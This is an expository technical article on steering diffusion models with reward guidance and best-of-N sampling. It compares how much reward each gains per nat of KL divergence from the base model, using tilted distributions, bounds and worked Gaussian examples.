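# Reward guidance and best-of-N sampling in diffusion models: how much reward each gains for its divergence from the base model

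## What are reward guidance and best-of-N sampling, and why limit the divergence from the base model?

Reward guidance and best-of-N sampling are two ways of steering a trained diffusion model toward outputs with high reward, without retraining it. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, such as images, by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, for example, turns a text prompt into a picture this way. The reward is a function $r(x)$ that assigns a number to a finished output $x$. Reward guidance uses the reward to adjust each denoising step. Best-of-N sampling runs the model $N$ times without adjusting the steps and keeps the output with the highest reward.

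Both methods change the distribution of outputs from $p$, the distribution of the unmodified model (the base model), to a new distribution $q$. Much of what makes an output good comes from $p$ and is not measured by the reward, so steering methods must be compared by how much reward each gains for a given divergence of $q$ from $p$.

### How a diffusion model generates

Training starts from clean data and destroys it. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix in Gaussian noise over $T$ steps, until only noise remains. In the notation of Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, the noisy sample at step $t$ is

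$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. A network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy sample. In a text-to-image model it also receives the prompt.

Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and then, for each step from $T$ down to 1, subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

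$$x_{t-1} = \big(x_t - c_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)/\sqrt{\alpha_t} + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ and the share of the predicted noise to remove is $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

Each step draws from a Gaussian whose mean is set by the network and whose variance $\sigma_t^2$ is fixed by the noise schedule. The original method typically needs 1,000 steps, according to the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025). The early steps settle the image's global structure, and the later ones add fine detail.

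Guidance adds a gradient to the score, which a diffusion model learns by predicting noise. The score at step $t$ is $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$, the gradient of the log-density of noisy samples. It points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. The ideal noise prediction is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so a network that predicts noise well has also learned the score.

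From the same prediction the sampler can jump straight to a guess at the clean output. This is the denoised estimate, which comes from a result in statistics called Tweedie's formula:

$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \approx \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

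The denoised estimate is an average over all the clean outputs that could have produced $x_t$, so it may not itself be a possible image. Suppose the data consist of a single pixel that is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and let $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. A noisy value of $x_t = 0.5$ makes $+1$ about four times as likely as $-1$, and the denoised estimate is 0.61, a grey that never occurs in the data. In real images the averaging causes blur, which Lai and colleagues describe as worst at high noise levels. This matters for any method that applies a reward to the denoised estimate partway through sampling, because the reward is then computed on something that is not yet an output.

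Many recent image generators, including FLUX.1, are flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and turn noise into data by following a learned velocity field. The steering methods and most of the theory apply to them with small changes.

### Two rewards

A reward can be as simple as JPEG file size. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues rewarded small files, fixing the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels so that file size depended only on how well the image compressed. They chose this reward because prompting cannot control file size. Image captions rarely mention it, so the model has had little chance to learn which images match a requested size.

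File size, as ordinary software computes it, has no usable gradient. A gradient measures how the reward changes when each pixel changes very slightly, but JPEG rounds its coefficients and the file has a whole number of bytes, so a tiny change to a pixel either does nothing or makes the size jump. This is mostly a limitation of the software, since *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes a re-implementation of JPEG that gradients can pass through. For many scientific rewards, such as physics simulations of how a molecule binds, no such re-implementation is available.

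ImageReward is a reward of the other kind, a neural network that predicts human preference. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, collected about 137,000 expert comparisons between images made for the same prompt, and trained the network to output a score $f(T,x)$ for prompt $T$ and image $x$. The training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_i) - f(T,x_j)\big),$$

averaged over pairs in which annotators preferred $x_i$ to $x_j$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Under this loss a one-point lead in score amounts to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring image. Because the score comes out of a neural network, backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to every pixel.

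On held-out comparisons, ImageReward agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, against 54.8% for a score based on CLIP, an older model of image-text similarity. The annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so ImageReward is about as reliable as one more annotator. That makes it useful, but its score is still far from a definition of a good picture.

### The two families and their controls

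*Steepest Guidance* (2026) divides methods for steering a model at inference time, meaning during generation rather than training, into guidance-based and selection-based methods. Most of the literature makes the same division.

A plain form of reward guidance, which *RadAG* (2026) sets out before proposing a cheaper variant, works as follows. At each step the sampler computes the denoised estimate, evaluates the reward on it, and differentiates the result with respect to the noisy sample. It then adds that gradient to the base model's own step:

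$$x_{t-1} = \text{(base model's step from } x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big).$$

The multiplier $s$ is the guidance scale, which may vary from step to step. Setting $s=0$ gives the base model, and a larger $s$ steers samples more strongly toward high reward. Each step requires backpropagating through the reward model and the generator, so this form of guidance needs a differentiable reward and a lot of memory.

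Best-of-N sampling requires much less. It draws $N$ independent outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The control is $N$, where $N=1$ gives the base model and larger values give higher reward. The method works as well for JPEG size as for ImageReward because it only compares finished outputs. Xu and colleagues used it to illustrate ImageReward, showing the top image out of 64 under several scorers. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) identifies a drawback, which is that the reward affects only the final selection and not the denoising that produces the candidates. If the base model almost never generates the desired kind of output, a modest $N$ will not find one.

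### Why reward alone is a poor goal

If the reward favours small JPEG files, the image that maximises it is a blank square of one colour. For a reward that favours large files, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports images that fill with high-frequency texture and lose their semantic content. The optimiser is working correctly in both cases, but file size does not indicate whether the picture shows the dog in the prompt.

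ImageReward does score how well an image matches the prompt, but it rates one image at a time, so its score cannot reflect whether a hundred images for the same prompt are nearly identical. Its ratings are also based on comparisons between images made by ordinary generators, so there is little assurance that they are reliable for images unlike those. When a sampler optimises such a score strongly, the score can keep rising while the images get worse, which is called reward over-optimisation.

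The base model has learned things that the reward leaves out. From its training data, it learned what photographs and paintings look like, what the words of a prompt refer to, and the range of pictures that fit one prompt. Singh and colleagues track divergence because staying close to the base model preserves capabilities that the reward does not capture. The separate roles of the base model and the reward are even clearer in protein design. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial written largely with biology in mind, treats the base distribution as the guarantee of "naturalness" and the reward as the measure of function, such as how tightly a protein binds its target.

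### Measuring the distance

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the steered distribution $q$ to the base distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the steered process and its probability under the base model, taken over outputs drawn from the steered process. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

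Two Gaussians of equal variance give the simplest calculation. Let $p$ have mean 0 and $q$ mean $m$, both with variance $\sigma^2$. The normalising constants cancel, so

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{x^2-(x-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2mx-m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Under $q$ the average of $x$ is $m$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Shifting a Gaussian's mean by one standard deviation produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the original. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so two standard deviations give 2 nats and three give 4.5. This formula applies directly to diffusion models, where every denoising step is a Gaussian with fixed variance and guidance shifts its mean.

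KL divergence is not symmetric. With $q$ first, it is infinite if steering generates something to which the base model gives zero probability, but fairly small if steering only removes some of what the base model generates. Suppose the cat faces left in half of the base model's pictures for "a cat" and right in the other half, and steering removes every left-facing cat but changes nothing else. Each remaining picture is now twice as probable, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only a tenth of the base distribution gives a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats.

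KL divergence counts all changes from the base model alike, whether or not they are wanted. In the same example, the KL divergence would still have been 0.69 nats if the discarded half had consisted of cats with five legs. A low value means only that little has changed. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that recent work has challenged the use of KL divergence as the penalty, though it remains the common starting point.

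### The objective, and how to read a trade-off curve

Putting reward and divergence together gives the objective that most of the theory uses. Choose the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

With reward strength $\lambda$, one more nat of divergence is worth accepting if it brings at least $1/\lambda$ more reward. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the best choice is to stay at the base model, and as $\lambda$ grows, the penalty matters less. Uehara and colleagues write $\alpha$ for $1/\lambda$. Some versions of the objective, such as the one in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), penalise the divergence of the whole denoising path, which is never smaller than the divergence of the outputs alone. If the objective penalises only the output divergence, its maximiser is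 the tilted distribution, proportional to $p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))$. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) takes this distribution as the target for guidance.

Fine-tuning has the same objective but changes the model's weights, after which ordinary sampling produces the steered outputs. Some fine-tuning methods optimise reward together with a divergence term, while others, including that of Black and colleagues, omit the divergence term. Fine-tuning requires a lot of computation once, whereas steering at inference time adds computation to every output but doesn't require training the diffusion model. It also works on a model that has already been fine-tuned. Reward guidance and best-of-N both steer at inference time and leave the weights fixed.

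For example, suppose the base distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is $x$. Shifting the mean by $m$ gives an average reward of $m$ and a KL divergence of $m^2/2$ nats from the base, so the objective is $m - m^2/(2\lambda)$, which is largest at $m=\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the average reward follows the curve $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which rises steeply at first and then flattens.

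A sample might also have a second Gaussian coordinate, independent of the first, that doesn't affect the reward. A less efficient method would shift both coordinates by $m$. It would still gain $m$ in reward, but its divergence would be $m^2$ nats, half of which comes from shifting the second coordinate.

| KL divergence (nats) | Reward, shifting only the rewarded coordinate | Reward, shifting both |
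|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 4.5 | 3.00 | 2.12 |

These columns give two reward-against-KL curves. On a plot, KL divergence is on the horizontal axis and average reward is on the vertical axis (some authors plot the win rate instead of average reward, meaning the share of steered outputs that score above the base model's). Each setting of a method's control gives one point, and the curve starts from the base model at zero divergence. One method's curve is better than another's where it has more reward at the same KL, as the first does in every row here. Comparing the highest reward each method reached would be misleading, because the clumsy method can also reach a reward of 3, but at 9 nats instead of 4.5.

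The control settings can't be compared directly either, because a guidance scale of 10 and an $N$ of 10 have no common unit. Singh and colleagues therefore varied the guidance scale from 1 to 50 and $N$ from 2 to 500 in a two-dimensional test problem, and compared the resulting curves of reward against divergence. Such curves can cross, and then the better method depends on how much divergence the user will accept. The curves also don't account for computing time, and each output at $N=500$ takes 500 complete runs of the model.

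## What is the best reward obtainable for a given KL divergence, and how close does best-of-N come?

The tilted distribution maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, so no steering method can achieve a higher average reward at the same divergence. Best-of-N often comes close to this maximum, and its divergence from the base model follows a simple formula in $N$. Most of this theory comes from work on language models, but it concerns probability distributions in general and applies to diffusion models wherever its assumptions hold.

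### The best possible curve

Written out in full, the tilted distribution is

$$q_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\big],$$

where the constant $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take any other distribution $q$ and substitute this formula into the KL divergence from $q$ to $q_\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \log Z_\lambda.$$

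Dividing by $\lambda$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z_\lambda - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda).$$

The left side is the objective, and only the last term on the right depends on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the objective is largest only at $q = q_\lambda$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses a Lagrange multiplier to prove the same result for finite sets of outputs. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses Jensen's inequality to obtain it for continuous variables.

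Suppose $q$ has the same KL divergence from the base model as $q_\lambda$. The two penalties are then equal, so $q$ cannot have more reward, because $q_\lambda$ maximizes the objective. Each value of $\lambda$ therefore gives one point on the best possible reward-against-KL curve, and raising $\lambda$ from zero traces the whole curve. Its slope at each point is $1/\lambda$, so each additional nat adds less reward than the one before.

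The same algebra shows how a method that falls slightly short must behave. At equal KL divergence from the base model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda) = \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_q[r]\big).$$

As Yang and colleagues point out, a method with nearly the best reward for a given KL divergence must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of outputs as the tilted one. This conclusion weakens as steering gets stronger, because with a larger $\lambda$ the same small shortfall in reward allows a larger difference between the distributions.

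In the earlier Gaussian example, with base distribution $N(0,1)$ and reward $x$, tilting multiplies $e^{-x^2/2}$ by $e^{\lambda x}$. Completing the square turns the product into a Gaussian with mean $\lambda$ and variance 1, which is the base distribution shifted by $\lambda$. Shifting the mean therefore gives the highest expected reward possible for a given KL divergence, $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

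A square root of this kind limits many other rewards too. Suppose that the reward of a base output has mean $\bar r$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with variance $\sigma^2$, in the precise sense that $\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda(r-\bar r)}] \le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian. Because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda)$ is not negative, the identity above gives, for any $q$ and any positive $\lambda$,

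$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \bar r \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this bound to explain why reward repeatedly grew like the square root of KL divergence in experiments. The limit depends on the tails of the reward under the base model and holds for any algorithm. If the tails are heavier than Gaussian, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence, and steering can gain more reward per nat.

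### What best-of-N samples from

Best-of-N never computes a tilt, but its output distribution has a short formula. Replace each output's reward with its rank $u$, the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher. If exact ties have probability zero, the rank of a random base output is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the reward. Best-of-N returns the output with the largest of $N$ such ranks. All $N$ ranks lie below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the largest has density $N u^{N-1}$. Writing $F(r(x))$ for the rank of $x$, the distribution of the selected output is

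$$q_N(x) = N\,F(r(x))^{N-1}\,p(x).$$

With $N=10$, the best outputs become ten times as probable as under the base model, and an output of median quality becomes about one-fiftieth as probable.

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under the density of the largest rank:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_N\,\|\,p) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\big(\log N + (N-1)\log u\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step follows because $\log u$ has mean $-1/N$ under this density. The divergence is 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.40 for ten and 3.62 for a hundred. Once $N$ is large, each doubling of $N$ adds about 0.69 nats.

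The formula doesn't depend on the reward. If there are no ties, choosing the best of four pictures gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the base model, whether the score is ImageReward or file size. A user of best-of-N therefore knows the divergence in advance. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) count this as an advantage over methods that must estimate their divergence from samples, because an optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate.

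### When the formula overstates the divergence

For several years, papers on language models treated $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-N returns the bad output only if all $N$ draws are bad, which has probability $2^{-N}$. The divergence is then

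$$\mathrm{KL}(q_N\,\|\,p) = \log 2 - h(2^{-N}),$$

where $h(a) = -a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. The true value never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

| $N$ | True KL, two equally likely outputs (nats) | $\log N - (N-1)/N$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
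| 100 | 0.69 | 3.62 |

The discrepancy comes from ties. After the first good output, further good draws are copies of it, so choosing among them changes nothing. Mroueh's proof makes this precise with the data processing inequality, the theorem that applying the same map to two random variables can't increase the KL divergence between them. Here the map takes a finely graded rank to an output, and in this example the output depends only on whether the rank is above or below one half. The formula gives the divergence between ranks, which is larger than the divergence between outputs.

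Ties matter little when the base model seldom repeats an output. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. It is nearly exact when $N^2\delta$ is far below 1, because a repeat among the $N$ draws is then unlikely. With $L$ equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off at around $N = L$. Language models sometimes have only a few plausible answers to a prompt. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's language model Gemma 9B on a few hand-picked prompts. For questions with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, the formula was already clearly too high at $N = 20$. They propose a better estimate based on the base model's probability of the selected output.

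Image generators are at the other extreme, since two runs from different noise almost never give the same picture. Beirami and colleagues proved their bound for finite sets of outputs, and Mroueh extended it to continuous ones, which covers diffusion models. Mroueh's condition for equality includes a one-to-one relation between outputs and scores, which no image reward satisfies, because many different pictures share a score. The derivation by ranks requires only that two of the $N$ candidates have no chance of an exact tie in score, and a learned score such as ImageReward comes very close to meeting that condition.

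The problem returns when the reward is coarse, however varied the pictures are. If the reward is a pass-or-fail filter that half of the base model's pictures pass, and best-of-N breaks ties at random, the divergence is exactly that of the two-output example. File size in whole bytes can also produce ties, but sizes vary so widely that ties should be rare among a few dozen pictures. When ties occur, a published curve that uses the formula places best-of-N too far to the right, so the method's true trade-off is at least as good as plotted.

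### Win rate: within one percentage point of the optimum

Suppose we compare the reward of a steered output with that of one fresh output from the base model. For best-of-N, the $N$ candidates and the fresh output are $N+1$ independent draws. Without ties, the fresh one is the best of them with probability $1/(N+1)$, so best-of-N wins $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for $N=4$ and 99% for $N=100$. Beirami and colleagues, who count a tie as half a win, prove that $N/(N+1)$ is an upper bound on best-of-N's win rate in general. With two equally likely outputs, the win rate of any steering method is at most 75%, because the base model gives the better output half the time and the steered output can then only tie.

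Gui and colleagues derived the highest win rate against the base model obtainable at a given KL divergence. A distribution's win rate is the average rank of its outputs, so the optimum is a tilted distribution that uses rank in place of reward and weights an output of rank $u$ by $e^{cu}$ for some constant $c$. They computed its win rate and KL divergence exactly and compared them with those of best-of-N. The difference in win rate is largest at $N=2$, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum wins 67.6% at the same divergence of 0.19 nats. The difference shrinks as $N$ grows. Their proof assumes that rewards are continuous and that no two outputs have the same score.

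The formula for $q_N$ explains this closeness. Its weight $u^{N-1}$ equals $e^{(N-1)\log u}$, so best-of-N is exactly the tilted distribution for a different reward, the logarithm of the rank $\log u$, with reward strength $N-1$. When $N$ is large, most selected outputs lie near the top of the ranking, where $\log u$ is almost the same as $u-1$.

Whether win rate is the right goal depends on what the reward's units mean. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate because preference judgements fix only the order of the outputs, so any increasing transformation of the scores would fit the judgements equally well. This argument is strongest for human preference, but even there the training loss of a model like ImageReward gives score differences a meaning, provided that people's choices follow the logistic curve the loss assumes. The argument doesn't apply to rewards like file size or a molecule's binding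 energy, where the size of a gain matters in itself, so the average reward is the natural measure for them.

### Mean reward: close in some cases, well short in others

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. Cubing every reward would not change which sample it selects, but it would change the tilted distribution and therefore the highest average reward obtainable at each KL divergence. Best-of-N can't be optimal in average reward for both the original and the cubed rewards, so how close it comes depends on how the reward is distributed.

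When the base distribution is $N(0,1)$ and the reward is $x$, best-of-N comes quite close to the optimum. Its average reward is the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian draws, while the highest average reward obtainable at the same KL divergence is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

| $N$ | KL (nats) | Best-of-N mean reward | Optimum at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
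| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-N obtains 91% of the reward possible at its KL divergence when $N=4$, and 94% when $N=1{,}000$. It falls short because it narrows the reward distribution. The tilted distribution keeps the base model's standard deviation of 1, while best-of-100 reduces it to 0.43. Part of best-of-100's divergence of 3.62 nats therefore comes from making the rewards more uniform, which doesn't raise their mean.

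Heavier tails make the loss larger. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which only the rarest of three outputs has a high reward. The outputs have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The figures below for $N=10$ come from the formulas above.

| | Poor output (0.016) | Middling output (0.164) | Good output (0.820) | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
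|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 6% | 54% | 40% | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Tilted distribution | 25% | 13% | 62% | 0.53 | 1.23 |

When none of the ten candidates is good, best-of-10 returns a middling one, so the middling output's share rises from 20% to 54%. This adds a lot of divergence for very little reward. The tilted distribution leaves a quarter of the probability on the poor output, which adds no divergence, and most of its divergence comes from making the good output more likely. In this example, plain best-of-N approaches the optimal curve only at about $N=50$.

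Yang and colleagues give the best-known argument that best-of-N is also near-optimal in mean reward. They consider outputs that are sequences of $m$ independent symbols, with a bounded reward that adds up over the symbols. If the KL budget is $\delta$ nats per symbol and $N = e^{m\delta}$, then as $m$ grows, best-of-N's reward per symbol approaches the optimum, and the KL divergence per symbol between best-of-N and the tilted distribution approaches zero.

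Both assumptions are strong. An image that satisfied them would be a mosaic of unrelated tiles, each scored separately. The division by $m$ also matters, because the per-symbol divergence can vanish even as the two distributions become easier to tell apart. In the Gaussian example, the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution at equal KL from the base rises from 0.23 nats for $N=10$ to 0.49 nats for $N=100$, though it falls from 16% to 13% of their KL from the base. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) addresses both restrictions. It replaces independent symbols with a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends on the one before, and examines whether the undivided KL divergence is also close to zero.

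In numerical tests by Yang and colleagues, best-of-N came closer to the optimum than their theorem guarantees. For randomly chosen distributions over more than a thousand outputs, the undivided divergence between the two stayed below 0.01 nats for every $N$ up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten outputs it stayed below 0.5 nats. These distributions were not sampled from real rewards, though, and the three-output example shows that one rare, excellent output can widen the gap.

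Mroueh offers a bound for finite $N$, without independent symbols, for rewards between $-M$ and $M$. With $N = e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the KL budget, the divergence from best-of-N to the tilted distribution is at most

$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,M\lambda\,\big(e^{2M\lambda}-1\big)\,e^{-\Delta/2}.$$

The bound does not show rapid convergence, despite its final factor, because $\lambda$ has to grow with the budget. A tilt of strength $\lambda$ on such a reward produces at most $2M\lambda$ nats, so $\lambda$ is at least $\Delta/(2M)$. At this minimum, the bound is already 0.61 nats at $N=2$, three times best-of-2's divergence from the base model, and it increases with $N$. The evidence that best-of-N achieves near-optimal mean reward therefore comes mainly from the long-sequence theorem and worked examples.

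*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a rough conversion between $N$ and the tilt strength $\lambda$. Under strong assumptions, it approximates best-of-N by a tilted distribution with $\lambda \approx \sqrt{2\log N}/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and a correction lowers $\lambda$ somewhat. In the Gaussian example with $N=100$, the corrected formula gives $\lambda = 2.37$, whereas matching the KL divergence gives 2.69.

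### The price in samples

For large $N$, the divergence of best-of-N from the base model is close to $\log N - 1$, so reaching a given divergence takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$ samples. In the Gaussian example, best-of-N needs about two million samples to reach an average reward five standard deviations above the base model's mean. At one second per sample, returning one image would take about 23 days. The divergence is then 13.5 nats, not much above the 12.5 at which the tilted distribution reaches the same reward. The tilted distribution here is $N(5,1)$, so a sampler that could shift the mean directly would need only one draw.

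Any rule that picks one of $N$ finished base samples, including best-of-N, needs $N$ to be at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. The rule can return an output from some set only if at least one of the $N$ draws falls in that set, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times the set's probability under the base model. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is therefore at most $N$, and the KL divergence is at most $\log N$. Selecting repeatedly during denoising is not bound by this limit, because divergence can accumulate across selections.

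For high-dimensional outputs, selecting each part separately could save many draws. Suppose the reward is the sum of ten independent parts, each with distribution $N(0,1)$. If a sampler could generate and select each part on its own, ten candidates per part would raise each part by 1.54 on average and the sum by 15.4, using a hundred draws of single parts. Choosing among complete outputs takes about a million draws to reach the same sum, since 15.4 is 4.9 standard deviations of the total. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses such additive rewards. The best possible curve is the same whether the parts are tilted separately or together, but best-of-N applied to the whole output becomes less efficient as the number of parts grows.

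Compared with other rules that only choose among finished samples, best-of-N uses many draws to keep its divergence low. Beirami and colleagues compare it with drawing outputs until one scores above a fixed threshold. If a share $w$ of the base model's outputs would pass, the threshold method needs $1/w$ draws on average, has a divergence of $\log(1/w)$ nats and wins $1 - w/2$ of its comparisons. At best-of-10's divergence of 1.40 nats, it averages only 4.1 draws, but it wins 87.7% of comparisons instead of 90.9%, and its mean reward in the Gaussian example is 1.28 instead of 1.54. If both methods average ten draws, the threshold method wins more often (95%) and has a higher mean reward (1.75), but its divergence is 2.30 nats. A user who is short of computing time and unconcerned about divergence might reasonably prefer the threshold method.

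### Soft best-of-N

Plain best-of-N has one control, and it can miss the optimal curve at every moderate setting. Soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduces, adds a second control. It draws $N$ outputs from the base model as before, but then selects one at random, giving candidate $x_i$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{\lambda r(x_j)}}.$$

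The paper's own $\lambda$ is the inverse of the one used here. At $\lambda=0$, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and the method reproduces the base model. As $\lambda$ grows with $N$ fixed, the method approaches plain best-of-N. As $N$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed, the output distribution converges to the tilted distribution $q_\lambda$.

In soft best-of-N, the probability of choosing a candidate depends on the size of its reward. In the three-output example, a middling candidate with reward 0.164 has little advantage over a poor one with 0.016, so soft best-of-N sometimes chooses the poor one over it, which plain best-of-N never does. With a suitable $\lambda$ for each $N$, soft best-of-N follows the optimal curve closely in that example, including at values of $N$ where plain best-of-N lies well below it.

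Convergence is fast in $N$. Writing $q_{N,\lambda}$ for the output distribution of soft best-of-N, the central bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\lambda\,\|\,q_{N,\lambda}) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p[e^{\lambda r}]}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda r}]^2}\right).$$

The error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ nats whenever the reward strength $\lambda$ is at most $\log(1+4N\varepsilon)$. With 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, $\lambda$ can be as high as 3.7.

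The variance term grows very quickly with $\lambda$. In the Gaussian example it is $e^{\lambda^2}-1$. At $\lambda=2$, where the tilted distribution lies 2 nats from the base model, about a thousand samples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 nats. At $\lambda=5$, the same guarantee requires more than a trillion. The guarantee may overstate the number needed, but the general limit on choosing among finished samples also applies here, so matching the tilted distribution's divergence of 12.5 nats takes at least 270,000 draws.

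Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce the compute per draw by taking the candidates from a smaller language model with distribution $p_S$. They correct for the substitution by adding $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\big(p(x)/p_S(x)\big)$ to the reward. As $N$ grows, the selected output again follows the tilted version of the large model, provided that the small model gives reasonable probability to everything the large one might produce. The correction requires the probability of a finished output under both models, which takes a single pass to compute for a language model but is much harder to compute for a diffusion model.

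## How does reward guidance steer denoising, and what does it approximate?

Reward guidance changes the denoising steps, so it can move far from the base model without the exponential number of samples that best-of-N needs. If the change is exact at every step, each run of the sampler produces one draw from the tilted distribution $q_\lambda$, however large $\lambda$ is. The exact change depends on an average over all the outputs that a noisy sample could still become. Practical methods replace that average with an approximation that takes less compute, and they differ mainly in which approximation they use.

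### Exact guidance

The average is the lookahead function,

$$h(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the clean outputs $x_0$ that the base model could still reach from the noisy sample $x_t$. A large value means that high-reward outputs are still likely. Uehara and colleagues work with $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log h$, which they call the soft value function, and they present nearly all inference-time methods, including those that select samples, as ways of approximating it.

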